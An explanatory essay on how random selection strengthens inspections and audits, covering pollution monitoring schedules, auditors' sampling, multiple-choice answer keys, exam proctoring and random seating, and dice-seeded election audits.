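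The intermittent schedules are still in force, but the EPA has stopped posting the dates. In 2023, 193 of 956 fine-particle sites ran intermittently. The federal rule, according to an August 2026 copy, J. J. Keller's *Operating schedules*, requires manual monitors at several kinds of station to run at least one day in three.

The inspector general recommended that the EPA give the calendar only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and the EPA agreed. The EPA's *Sampling Schedule Calendar* web page, last updated in October 2025, has calendars up to 2024 and a note to ask a regional contact for later ones.

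A fixed cycle is predictable even when its dates are kept secret. If the six-day cycle continues from the 2024 calendar, anyone can work out the later dates by counting. A factory manager could also watch when the technician comes to change the filter. And the local governments that Zou suspects of timing their warnings still receive the dates.

A random calendar would remove the cycle, but Zou points out two difficulties. Drawing the dates at short notice would disrupt the fieldwork and laboratory analysis. Drawing them a year ahead would be easier for the staff, but local officials would then know the dates and might share them with polluters.

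More frequent monitoring is another remedy. Zou found a much smaller gap at sites that ran one day in three, although the inspector general's later results cast doubt on that. His finding need not conflict with the Chilean one, because vendors who are inspected more often can learn where inspectors don't look, while factories have no such lenient habits to learn from a filter.

The simplest solution is to monitor all the time, which leaves no unmonitored days to exploit unless somebody turns the monitor off. Continuous monitors cost more to install, but the EPA Office of Inspector General puts the average yearly cost of one at $22,456, compared with $41,151 for a monitor that uses filters.

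### Surprise and local knowledge

Most inspectorates can't watch everything, and choosing what to inspect at random makes no use of what their staff know. Police who check for drunk drivers, for example, usually know which road is the worst. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in India that randomly assigned checkpoints to stay in one place or rotate, and also varied how often police ran them.

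Suppose 100 drunk drivers are out each night, 60 on the main road, 25 on a second and 15 on a third. A checkpoint that stays on the main road stops 60 of them at first. One that moves to a road drawn at random each night stops 33 on average. The fixed checkpoint is better until 27 of the 60 drivers on the main road have learned to go another way. If drivers learn slowly or have no other route, police stop more of them by staying on the road they know most drunk drivers use than by being unpredictable.

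Rotation can also be predictable, since a fixed order of roads would be as easy to anticipate as the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport were before the airport adopted its patrol software.

The main evidence for letting officials choose which plants to inspect comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that visits officials chose using their own judgment were better at finding the worst polluters than random visits. An official may know which plants have old equipment or angry neighbours, and a draw that gives every plant the same chance doesn't use that knowledge.

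This does not contradict the Chilean result, because the Gujarat study randomized which plants were inspected and the Chilean study randomized the day. An official's knowledge is mostly about which plants are dirty, so he could choose the plant himself. He could then pick the date at random, because a plant that can clean up for a day benefits mostly from knowing when he will come.

His choice of plants can still become predictable. If he always visits the same suspects, the managers of other plants will realise that he won't inspect them. Suppose he has 20 visits to make among 100 plants, 10 of which are serious polluters, and his list of 25 suspects includes 8 of those 10. The table compares three ways to use the visits. In each, he picks the plants within each group by random draw.

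| Plan | Chance of a visit: suspects | Chance of a visit: other plants | Serious polluters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from all 100 plants | 20% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Visit suspects only | 80% | 0% | 6.4 |
| 12 visits to suspects, 8 to others | 48% | 10.7% | 4.1 |

Visiting only suspects finds the most polluters at first but leaves 75 plants free to pollute. With the gain of 1 and loss of 9 from earlier examples, a plant needs at least a 10% chance of a visit to be deterred. The mixed plan gives every plant a higher chance than that and still finds twice as many polluters as the simple draw. The official uses his judgment to set the probabilities, then uses them to pick plants at random.

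The eight visits outside the list also test his judgment. If he visits only suspects, he will never learn that he has missed two serious polluters. Under the mixed plan, each round has about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them, and the chance of having found one rises to about two in three after five rounds.

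## Accountants choosing which records to check

Accountants who audit a company's books rarely have time to examine every invoice and payment, so they check a sample. Auditing standards allow them to pick the sample by hand, and they often do this instead of drawing it at random.

### What the standards allow

The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard ISA 530, defines haphazard selection as picking items without a structured technique. The auditor is still supposed to avoid conscious bias and predictability, such as skipping records that are hard to find or always choosing the first entry on a page. The standard lists this as one of the principal selection methods, along with random selection and systematic selection (such as taking every 50th record). It rules out haphazard selection only for statistical sampling,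 in which the auditor uses probability theory to work out how far the sample might differ from the full set of records.

ISA 530 requires every item to have a chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. An auditor who draws a statistical sample knows each item's chance and can adjust her estimate for any differences, but she can't do this if she picks the items by hand, because she doesn't know the chances.

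The US rules for auditors of public companies are similar. For tests of details, which check whether recorded amounts are right, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2315* names haphazard selection as an acceptable way to get a representative sample. For tests of controls, which check whether staff followed procedures such as approving payments, *AS 2315* mentions only random-based selection, but as one option rather than a requirement.

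A survey of practising auditors published in 2002 indicated that most audit samples were nonstatistical and that haphazard selection was the usual method. Later evidence covers firms' policies rather than how often auditors use the method. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover questioned sampling experts at six large international firms. Five of the firms allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, but only one of them required a larger sample when it was used. All six allowed it in tests of details, and three of them required a larger sample. The audit guide of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, suggests that any such increase should be between 10% and 50%.

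In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council reviewed the seven largest audit firms' methods in 2022/23. According to its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, five of them had no preferred way of selecting samples for tests of details and left the choice to the audit team.

### Experiments with bins, vouchers and lists

The statisticians W. Edwards Deming and Herbert Arkin warned in the 1950s that hand-picked samples might be biased. In response, some experts on audit sampling advised auditors to take up to twice as many items. Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001), in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*, tested that advice by having 142 people pick haphazard samples of different sizes from two populations. According to the researchers' own summary in the Journal of Accountancy, *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001), the participants were final-year accounting students, and one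 population consisted of items in inventory bins and the other of vouchers.

The size and location of the items influenced the students' choices, so some kinds of item appeared too often. Larger samples made no significant difference to this bias in one population and reduced it by a small but statistically significant amount in the other. The researchers concluded that people may be unable to follow the guidance to ignore an item's physical features. Experienced auditors might do better than students, but they get little feedback that would help, since nobody tells them when they favour certain vouchers.

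Auditors also pick records from lists. *Haphazard sampling* (Hall, Higson and colleagues, 2012) compared haphazard samples from lists of records with random ones. Their 2013 summary, *Haphazard Sampling*, reports three experiments that found several differences between the two. The researchers had expected people to save effort, aim for a varied sample and respond to how the entries looked. Saving effort and responding to appearance give some entries a better chance of being picked than others. Aiming for variety makes each pick depend on the earlier ones, as when people avoid repeats while making up random digits.

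This dependence isn't always harmful. Suppose a clerk enters ten false payments in a row, filling one page of a ledger. An auditor who picks one entry from every page will find exactly one. If each entry instead had an independent 10% chance of selection, she would miss all ten 35% of the time. But she would find two or more 26% of the time, and several false payments look more like fraud than a single one, which could pass for a mistake.

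### Why a larger sample can make things worse

Unequal chances of selection distort an estimate when the items people tend to overlook have a different error rate from the rest. Suppose a company has 100,000 vouchers, half of them large and half small. Errors appear in 2% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, so the true error rate is 6%. If an auditor is three times as likely to pick a large voucher as a small one, three-quarters of her sample will be large. On average, she will estimate the error rate at 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%.

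| Vouchers checked | Random selection: middle 95% of estimates | Haphazard selection: middle 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% to 10.7% | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| 400 | 3.7% to 8.3% | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| 1,600 | 4.8% to 7.2% | 3.0% to 5.0% |

As the sample grows, the haphazard estimates cluster more tightly around 4%. With 100 vouchers, the auditor's margin of error is wide enough to often include the true rate, but with 1,600, she will be wrongly confident that the rate is well below 6%.

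The bias has a simple general form:

average estimate − true error rate = cov(w, e) / mean(w)

Here w is an item's relative chance of selection, and e is 1 if the item has an error and 0 if it doesn't. Their covariance is negative when items with errors are less likely to be selected. In the example it is −0.04 and the average w is 2, so the estimate is two percentage points too low. If errors are unrelated to the features that attract the auditor, the covariance is zero and her habit doesn't bias the estimate. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula. AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017), a chapter of its audit guide, likewise explains that whether a sample is representative depends on how the auditor selected it, not on its size.

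Larger samples can still help an auditor who only wants to find at least one error. In tests of controls, she typically expects no breaches of the rules, and the figures that Christensen and colleagues collected imply samples of 22 to 59 records. If 10% of records contain a breach, a random sample of 22 will miss them all about 10% of the time (0.9²² = 0.098). If those records are half as likely to be picked as the others, a haphazard sample of 22 will miss them all 30% of the time. Increasing the sample by half, the most the AICPA suggests, reduces this to 17%, and doubling the sample reduces it to 9%.

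Doubling the sample therefore makes up for a two-to-one bias in this narrower task. But an auditor doesn't know how strong her own bias is, and if she never picks a certain kind of record, no increase in sample size will make up for that.

### What a dishonest bookkeeper can gain

Someone exploiting an inspector's timetable needs to have seen earlier visits or have some cue to the next one. A bookkeeper who prepares the records only needs to know what sort of record auditors tend to overlook, and he can often decide what a false record looks like and where to file it.

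Suppose an auditor checks 2% of vouchers and again favours large ones by three to one. A large voucher then has a 3% chance of selection and a small one a 1% chance. The bookkeeper can't predict any of her picks, but he can lower his risk by making all his false vouchers small. If he makes 50, she has a 39% chance of finding at least one. With a random draw, her chance would be 64%, whatever their size.

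Her habit also weakens deterrence. By the threshold g/(g + L), a 2% chance of discovery deters him from falsifying a voucher if he would lose at least 49 times as much by being caught as he would gain by getting away with it. At 1%, the loss has to be at least 99 times the gain. Her estimate also gets worse, because he has moved the errors to where she seldom looks.

The Hall experiments tested people who pick records, not people trying to hide something, so they didn't measure how often bookkeepers take advantage of these habits. A bookkeeper can also benefit from the bias without understanding it. If he keeps false vouchers small so that each one seems unimportant, an auditor who favours large vouchers will miss more of them.

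### Judgment for known risks, a draw for the rest

Auditors have good reasons to choose some records deliberately. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* gives the example of a company that has recorded $2 million of new equipment and buildings. Five large additions make up $1.6 million, and 400 small ones make up the rest. A random sample of 25 from all 405 would miss all five large additions 73% of the time. An auditor who chooses to check those five covers 80% of the money.

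The usual solution is to split the records. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item that is too important to leave to sampling, such as one that could contain a material error by itself. They can sample from the rest, since they usually have no special knowledge about those items. All six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed required or encouraged auditors to check every item above a set amount, but all six also allowed haphazard selection for the rest, where a random draw would help most.

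The split also keeps the estimate sound. Suppose the auditor finds that the five large additions are overstated by $10,000 in total. She then draws 20 of the 400 small ones at random and finds overstatements of $1,500. She has checked one in twenty, so she multiplies by 20 to estimate $30,000 for the small additions. Adding the $10,000 gives a total of $40,000. If she had chosen the 20 because they looked suspicious, multiplying by 20 would probably exaggerate the total. And if she checked only suspicious records, she would never learn about errors in the others, just as the official in Gujarat who visits only suspects never learns about violations elsewhere.

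Auditors can also use judgment to set each record's chance of being drawn. They can group unpaid customer bills by age and sample the oldest more heavily, because customers are less likely to pay them. In monetary unit sampling, auditors draw individual dollars and check the records that contain them, so a $1,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be chosen as a $100 one. A person picking records might also favour large ones, but with this method the auditor knows the size of the bias.

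Monetary unit sampling also avoids a weakness of fixed cutoffs. If a bookkeeper knows that auditors check every payment above $25,000, he can split a false payment of $100,000 into five of $20,000. When auditors draw individual dollars at random, splitting the payment doesn't change the chance that they select part of it. If the account totals $2 million and they draw 40 dollars independently, they have an 87% chance of hitting at least one of the 100,000 false dollars.

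The PCAOB notes that statistical sampling requires extra training and design work. But auditors can draw records at random without doing a full statistical evaluation, and Christensen and colleagues point out that a program like Excel makes the draw straightforward. Retrieving awkward records adds expense, but it may be worthwhile because an auditor picking by hand might skip them. Under the AUASB standard, an auditor who can't check a selected record by any suitable means must count it as an error, so a bookkeeper can't avoid a finding by losing the file.

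### Has software replaced picking by hand?

Software has made random selection easy, but not universal. The FRC found that sampling was still common at the seven British firms despite new tools for analysing data. Some of the firms' programs drew a random sample, while others only calculated how many items to check, and the team picked them.

American evidence is similarly mixed. CPA.com and AICPA's *Audit Transformation Report* (2025) surveyed an unrepresentative sample of 54 accounting firms. Some used AI to improve sample selection, but 22% had no automated tools for any of the tasks listed. About 40% expected advanced technology to reduce the need for sampling. None of these figures measures haphazard selection directly, so they don't show how common it still is.

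The survey also found practices that could make audits easier to anticipate. To save time, 85% of firms reused the previous year's audit files as a starting point, and 79% assigned the same staff for continuity. These firms don't necessarily check the same records every year, but people's habits when they try to act randomly can last at least a year, so a bookkeeper who has watched the same auditor before may have a good idea of what the auditor will overlook.

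Software could remove the need to sample by testing every record. *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (Huang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to purchase transactions. This testing depends on usable data, and *Analytics in external audit*, from the accountants' institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), reports that checking clients' data remains one of the hardest and slowest parts of the work.

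Even with good data, if the software flags 1% of 100,000 payments, an auditor has 1,000 to investigate and may be tempted to pick a few by hand. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) describes a related worry among regulators that auditors who find too many unusual items will ignore them and go back to sampling the whole population. An auditor could instead investigate the most serious items and draw a random sample of the other flagged ones. She would also need to sample the payments that the software didn't flag, because a bookkeeper who knows its rules can make false entries that pass.

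New rules may clarify how auditors should use such tools. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, with comments due by December 15. The proposal does not change ISA 530, the standard that permits haphazard selection.

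## Exams: proctors' checks and the placing of correct answers

A pattern in the answer key of a multiple-choice exam can help a student guess answers she doesn't know. She can also cheat more easily if she can predict when the proctor, the person supervising the exam, won't be looking. Researchers have studied answer keys in detail but know very little about where proctors look.

### From middle answers to balanced keys

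*Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that people writing a single multiple-choice question preferred to put the correct answer in the middle rather than at the ends, by up to three or four to one. People guessing the answer to an isolated question had the same preference. In a typical test with four options, about 55% of wrong answers were in the two central positions.

If test makers left the answers where the writers put them, guessers would benefit from choosing B or C. Most test makers therefore balance the key, placing the answers so that each letter is correct about equally often and no letter is correct too many times in a row. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) describes the rules that Israel's national testing institute used for its university entrance test until 1999. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each letter had to be correct between four and nine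 times, and never more than three times in a row. Each letter also had to be correct at least once in any stretch of about a dozen questions. Keys also needed a few short runs to look random. In a simulation, only about 17% of randomly drawn keys met these rules.

The makers of the SAT, an American college entrance test, kept their rules secret, so Bar-Hillel and Attali inferred them from ten published tests.

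| Same letter correct in a row | Runs in ten SATs | Runs expected in random keys |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 916 | 828 |
| Twice | 152 | 162 |
| Three times | 20 | 32 |
| Four or more times | 0 | 7 |

On questions with five options, the correct letter was the same as the previous one 16% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Every letter also appeared in every ten-question section, although a random key of that length would leave out at least one letter about half the time.

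Like the sequences people produce in the laboratory, these keys have too few repeats, but here test makers were almost certainly following a policy. The keys are therefore better evidence of what test makers think a random key looks like than of how well test makers randomize. Balancing a key stops guessers from relying on the middle letters, but it gives them another hint, because a letter that has often been correct is now less likely to be correct again.

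### What a guesser can gain

Suppose a section has 25 questions with five options, and each letter is correct exactly five times. A student knows 20 of the answers, which are five As, five Bs, four Cs, four Ds and two Es. The remaining answers must be one C, one D and three Es. If she answers E to all five, she gets three right, while random guessing would get one right on average.

Real answer keys are less strictly balanced, so the gain is smaller. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated test takers who answered the questions they knew, counted how often each letter appeared among those answers, and gave the least common letter for every other question. The table shows the results for the verbal part of the SAT, which had a top score of 800.

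| Questions known | Correct guesses | Extra SAT points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 13 |
| 70% | 28% | 16 |
| 50% | 26% | 14 |
| 30% | 23% | 14 |
| 10% | 21% | 10 |

The gain is small, but about 50% larger than the estimated effect of coaching on the verbal score. The simulated test takers were always right about the questions they thought they knew, whereas real students make mistakes, which would distort their counts and probably reduce the gain.

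The SAT at that time deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. It has since dropped the deduction, according to the blog post *a better way to fill in those missing bubbles in the standardized test* (2026). Without it, the same improvement in guessing would earn a fifth fewer raw points, because a correct guess would no longer also avoid a penalty.

Few students seem to have exploited balanced keys. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no advice to do so in coaching guides, although a mathematics professor told them he had used a similar method when he got a perfect score on the quantitative SAT.

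### What a random key costs

With a random answer key, every blind guess has the same chance of being right, whatever the other answers are. The test maker can also announce that the key is random without helping anyone guess. The Israeli institute switched to random keys in 1999 because of this research.

If correct answers are placed at random, a long run of the same letter might make students doubt correct answers. People do avoid repeats when they have no other information. Bar-Hillel and Attali showed 141 students a question with only the position of its correct answer marked, then asked them to guess the position for the next question. Only 12 chose the same position again, about a third of the number expected by chance.

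Students in a real exam avoid repeats much less. Among 551 people who scored about as well as random guessers on the Israeli test, 22% of answers repeated the previous letter, close to the 25% expected by chance. Bar-Hillel and Attali rearranged two sections so that the first seven correct answers were all B, and found no clear sign that students avoided B. Fewer than 300 people took each rearranged section, which may be too few to detect a small effect.

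Another drawback of random keys is that some versions of a test may be slightly easier than others. Attali and Bar-Hillel found that questions with the correct answer in the middle are easier and distinguish less well between strong and weak students. In a 25-question section with four options, a random key will usually put between 8 and 17 correct answers in the two middle positions. The differences between versions should be minor, since *Does the position of response options in multiple-choice tests matter?* (2017) reports that position affects difficulty only very slightly. *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, 2004) concludes that random keys are better than balanced ones, and these small drawbacks give little reason to disagree.

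### How much proctors miss

The University of Toronto's *Invigilation* page encourages proctors to circulate regularly around the exam room. Proctors may have predictable habits, but nobody seems to have published a study of the routes they take or of whether students can predict them. There is also no good evidence on how a remote proctor divides attention among many students on a screen.

The available studies instead measure whether proctors notice cheating at all. The exam security company Caveon sent undercover test takers to more than 100 professional exams in the United States, some in test centres and some remote. According to Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026), proctors missed more than 90% of the scripted attempts to cheat or steal questions. In test centres, 52% of the undercover test takers got at least one phone into the room. Of those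 with a hidden phone, 85% photographed questions, and proctors caught only 18%, always after they had taken the photos. In remote exams, 60% finished with someone else in the room.

Caveon sells a competing way to monitor exams, and the organisations that hired it may not be typical. Still, its results suggest that many exams have a problem that less predictable patrols alone wouldn't solve. If a proctor detects 10% of attempts, cheating benefits a student on average unless the penalty for being caught is at least nine times as large as the gain from getting away with it. When Caveon's testers were caught, they usually got only a verbal warning.

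Proctoring can still deter students who overestimate it. *Examining the Examiners* (2021) reports a survey in which students largely believed that online proctoring deters cheating, though most thought they could still cheat, particularly with a second device. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a study of 648 students in two online courses, where average scores were 13.5 and 18.6 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier terms without it. Less cheating probably explains part of the difference, but the stress of being recorded may have lowered scores too.

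Topaz and Bahl also analyse a 2026 economics course at Brown University, where 59 students averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a proctored final. The correlation between students' two scores was 0.06. Unauthorized use of AI on the midterm could explain this, but so could a final that tested very different skills, and the scores don't show who cheated.

Some exam providers no longer consider remote supervision good enough. The accountants' body ACCA moved its scheduled exams back to test centres in March 2026, except in countries where it has no centres (ACCA, *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*). Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that online safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating methods, particularly those involving AI (Scottish Financial News, *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*).

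### Choosing which recordings to review

Many remote exams use software to flag suspicious behaviour, and a person then reviews the recording. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested one such program on 30 computer science students. They asked six to cheat using methods they chose themselves and five others to act nervously. The software flagged none of the cheaters. Human reviewers, who didn't know who was cheating, caught one and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

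The reviewers found whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted, so they could miss any cheating it had not flagged. Software can do better when the kinds of cheating are known in advance. Taj, Wazan and Bey (2026), in *The three-eyed invigilator*, report a 90% detection rate with a rotating camera and AI, but they tested only six scripted kinds of cheating.

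A Dutch university recommends always reviewing the 20% of recordings with the highest suspicion scores. In Bergmans and colleagues' experiment, that group included only one of the six cheaters when the program used its default settings. A random 20% would have included 1.2 of them on average, so the scores did no better than chance, although six cheaters are too few to judge the program precisely. If the university never reviews anything else, a student who keeps her score low can be sure that nobody will watch her recording.

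The university could split its reviews between suspects and a random draw, like the official in Gujarat. With 30 recordings and time to review six, staff could watch the three most suspicious and draw three at random from the other 27. Each of those 27 students would then have an 11% chance of a review. But if reviewers recognise only one cheater in six, a cheater among the 27 has a 1.9% chance of being caught, and cheating is worthwhile unless the loss is at least 53 times the gain. No trial seems to have compared randomly drawn recordings with those the software ranks highest.

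Random selection has helped to test the reviewers themselves. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), who work for Duolingo, randomly selected 170 sessions of the company's remote English test in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong. They added false alerts that the test taker had copied text from another source. The proctors didn't know about the experiment, and they rejected only 50% of the false alerts.

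Duolingo then told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second round with another 170 sessions, they rejected 71% of the false alerts. They also rejected more of the genuine ones, 13%, up from 9%, but nobody knows how many of those test takers had really cheated. Belzak and colleagues suggest using simulated cheating in future studies to measure how much cheating proctors miss.

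Proctors also treated groups of test takers differently. In the first round, they rejected 68% of false alerts about Western test takers but only 18% of those about Chinese ones. These figures come from 25 and 28 people, and the gap was smaller in the second round. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that proctors were less likely to report violations by people of similar nationality to their own. Some proctors are consistently stricter than others, according to research quoted in TOEFL Resources' *educational measurement on remote proctoring*. Assigning recordings to proctors at random would stop students from seeking out a lenient one, but it wouldn't make the proctors fairer.

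### Random seats and shuffled questions

Random seating makes it harder for friends to copy from each other and can help show whether they did. Levitt and Lin studied a science course with 242 students at a leading American university (*Catching Cheating Students*, working paper 2015, published in *Economica* in 2020). For the third midterm, the students chose their own seats and one teaching assistant supervised them. Two students reported cheating.

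For the final exam, students again chose their seats. Staff recorded the choices before moving everyone to randomly assigned seats. The exam also had four proctors instead of one, and two versions with the questions in different orders.

Levitt and Lin looked for pairs of students with too many identical wrong answers. They used each student's other results to estimate the probability p of each answer to a question. If students i and j work independently, the number of wrong answers they should share is:

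expected shared wrong answers = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ, summed over every wrong option on every question

Shared wrong answers turned out to be better evidence than shared correct ones, which two good students will often have anyway.

| Pairs of students | Extra shared wrong answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm, sat side by side | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Final, chose adjacent seats | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Final, assigned adjacent seats | 0.1 | 0.19 |

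The average for the other pairs in the midterm was about 2.3, so sitting side by side raised the number by nearly half. About 9% of these neighbouring pairs were among the most suspicious 0.5% of all pairs, and Levitt and Lin concluded that at least 10% of the class had cheated.

Studying together is an unlikely explanation for the midterm results. If friends made the same mistakes because they studied together, students who chose adjacent seats for the final should still have shared extra wrong answers after staff separated them, and they didn't. Some friends may have chosen to sit apart by then, though, since the professor had already threatened to ask Levitt and Lin to catch the cheaters.

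The experiment can't show how much random seating reduced cheating, because the extra proctors, the second version and the professor's threat all came at the same time. Random seating does make it hard to plan copying with a friend, since in a class this size the chance that a particular friend ends up in an adjacent seat is less than 1%.

A student can still copy from a stranger, which is why exam staff also shuffle the questions. Levitt and Lin's students received one of two versions at random. A student with two neighbours then has a 75% chance that at least one of them has the same version. If staff alternate the versions along each row, neither neighbour has the same one. Students can predict this pattern, but they can't exploit it if they can't choose their seats. However, students two seats apart get the same version, and in the midterm, such pairs with someone sitting between them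 also shared too many wrong answers. Rotating three versions along the row would give those students different versions too.

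## Public draws: dice in election audits and lotteries for audits in Brazil

Election officials have to prove that they chose their samples at random, because the losing side may suspect them and a rigged sample can look exactly like an honest one. Many therefore draw their samples in public with a committed random device. This is a source of chance that they commit to using in advance, under a fixed rule, so that nobody can steer or redo the draw unnoticed. American officials roll dice to choose which ballots to recount, and Brazil's federal government used lottery machines to choose which towns to audit.

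### Why nobody may know the sample early

Most Americans vote on paper, and machines count the ballots. A software fault or a hacker can change the machines' totals but not the paper, so auditors count some of the ballots by hand and compare the results.

Suppose a state has 1,000 precincts (voting districts) and auditors recount 100 of them. If someone alters the totals in ten precincts without knowing the sample, there is a 35% chance that the auditors miss all ten. If he learns the sample while precincts are still reporting, he can alter ten precincts outside it, and the recount will miss them all. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) therefore advises officials to draw the sample only when nobody can change the results any more. It also warns that just knowing the biases of the selection method may be enough to defeat an audit. Officials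 would introduce such biases if they picked precincts by hand, as accountants do in haphazard selection.

The public needs a way to check after the draw that nobody influenced it. Watching the draw is not always enough, because a skilled cheat can swap dice without observers noticing.

### From dice to ballots

In late May 2026, Georgia's secretary of state invited the public to the start of an audit of that month's primary elections, according to WABE's *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*. Twenty people each rolled a ten-sided die. Their digits formed a seed, a short random number from which a public algorithm computes the whole selection. Pennsylvania officials used a similar process in November 2023 to get the seed 45030941235188209407, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania's election audit starts with a roll of the dice*.

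Before anyone rolls a die, officials should publish the results and a numbered list of everything they might check. When they audit individual ballots, they use a ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each box or batch contains.

An algorithm then combines the seed with the list. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the California county's seed as 92657835917072365834 and identifies the program that used it, which the cryptographer Ron Rivest wrote. Observers can reproduce the sample with another program that uses SHA-256, a public formula that turns any text into a number of up to 78 digits. The same text always produces the same number, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. The only known way to get a desired number is to try one text after another.

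To choose the first ballot, such a program applies SHA-256 to the seed followed by a 1. For the second ballot it uses the seed followed by a 2, and so on. It divides each result by the number of ballots, N, and keeps the remainder:

position of ballot i = (SHA-256 of seed and i) mod N + 1

Suppose three boxes hold 300, 450 and 250 ballots, so N is 1,000. If the remainder is 511, the position is 512, which is the 212th ballot in the second box. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can repeat the calculation, so officials can't replace an inconvenient ballot without being noticed.

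Finally, people count the selected ballots by hand. In Georgia, workers in all 159 counties compared the words printed on the ballots with the machines' totals for two contests. This was a risk-limiting audit, in which officials check enough ballots to keep the chance of confirming a wrong winner below a set limit. They need more ballots when the margin is narrow.

Ballot counters do better if they don't know what total they are supposed to find. In Boulder County, Colorado, in 2008, the counters did not see the machines' totals. When their count for one batch didn't match the machine's, staff discovered that they had forgotten to give the counters three of its ballots.

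### Dice for every pick or only for the seed

According to *Election Audits* (Cordero, 2006), no state that required election audits at the time specified how to choose the sample. Cordero objected to using software to choose it because the public can't see what the software does. With David Wagner and David Dill, he proposed rolling one ten-sided die for each digit of a precinct's number. If four dice show 7, 3, 2 and 3, officials audit precinct 7,323. They roll again if no precinct has that number or they have already chosen it. Some officials welcomed the idea, while others worried that dice would remind people of gambling.

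Calandrino and colleagues thought dice alone were too easy to rig. Suppose one of the four dice never shows a number below 5. An attacker who doesn't know which digit that die will decide can still safely alter the results of any precinct whose number contains only digits from 0 to 4, such as 1,420. Of the 10,000 four-digit numbers, 625 qualify. Rolling for every pick is also slow. At five seconds a roll, choosing 400 precincts takes more than half an hour, and tired people make mistakes and take shortcuts.

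They proposed using dice only for the seed. Each participant, who could be an official, a candidate or a concerned citizen, rolls five dice ten times in private and seals the 50 digits in an envelope. Officials later open the envelopes in front of observers, and a computer merges all the digits into one seed. It feeds the seed into a cryptographic generator, an algorithm that turns a short random number into a long sequence nobody can predict without the seed. People don't have to trust that computer, because they can run the same calculation themselves.

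One honest participant is enough to make this sample unpredictable, as long as she keeps her digits secret until the envelopes are opened. Poor dice hardly matter, because even if each of her dice could show only three of the ten digits, she could still produce 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) different sheets.

This method's weakness is that few voters understand a cryptographic generator, although they can check its output. Cordero found that public perception sometimes forced him to give up technically better methods for simpler ones. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Orange County compromise by having people roll dice in public to produce a single seed, and a computer then generates the random numbers from it.

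A seed also makes it practical to give precincts different chances of being audited. A large precinct can contain more false votes than a small one, so auditors may want a higher chance of checking it. Rivest (2008), in *A "Sum of Square Roots" (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, considers a state with 5,000 precincts, each with its own probability of an audit. Officials could roll six dice for each precinct to get a random number between 0 and 1, and audit the precinct if the number is no higher than its probability. That would take 30,000 rolls, or more than 83 hours at ten seconds each, whereas his method takes 15 rolls and a pocket calculator.

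Boulder County used it in November 2008. Five people each rolled three dice in private, which gave the seed 702758241994347. To get the random number for batch 000149, staff or observers put the batch number's first two digits (00) in front of the first five digits of the seed (70275). They do the same with the other two pairs of digits and the rest of the seed, then add three square roots:

√0070275 + √0182419 + √4994347 = 265.0943 + 427.1054 + 2234.8036 = 2927.0033

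The part after the decimal point, 0.0033, is the batch's random number. The county divided a threshold based on the batch's size, 0.0268, by the unrounded random number and got about 8.2. It audited the batches with the highest ratios, so it was more likely to pick large batches but could still pick small ones. It chose most of the contests in a similar way, and was ten times as likely to pick one with a 2% margin as one with a 20% margin. Officials could also add batches that looked suspicious.

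### How long a seed has to be

A seed of s digits can take 10ˢ values, so it can produce at most 10ˢ different samples. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 precincts out of 1,000, so even a 20-digit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible samples. This is a problem only if an attacker runs the public algorithm on every possible seed and finds precincts that few of the samples include.

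With a one-digit seed there are only ten possible samples. A given precinct has a 10% chance of being in each sample, so the chance that it is in none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker can therefore find about 350 precincts that no audit will reach. Longer seeds make the coverage more even. The table shows how often an attacker escapes detection by altering the ten precincts that appear in the fewest samples.

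| Digits in the seed | Possible samples | Chance that the audit misses all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | about 74% |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 46% |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 38% |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 35% |

An attacker who looks for the best combination of ten precincts can do somewhat better with a short seed, but with a 20-digit seed he gains practically nothing. Trying every 20-digit seed would also take him about 3,000 years at a billion seeds a second.

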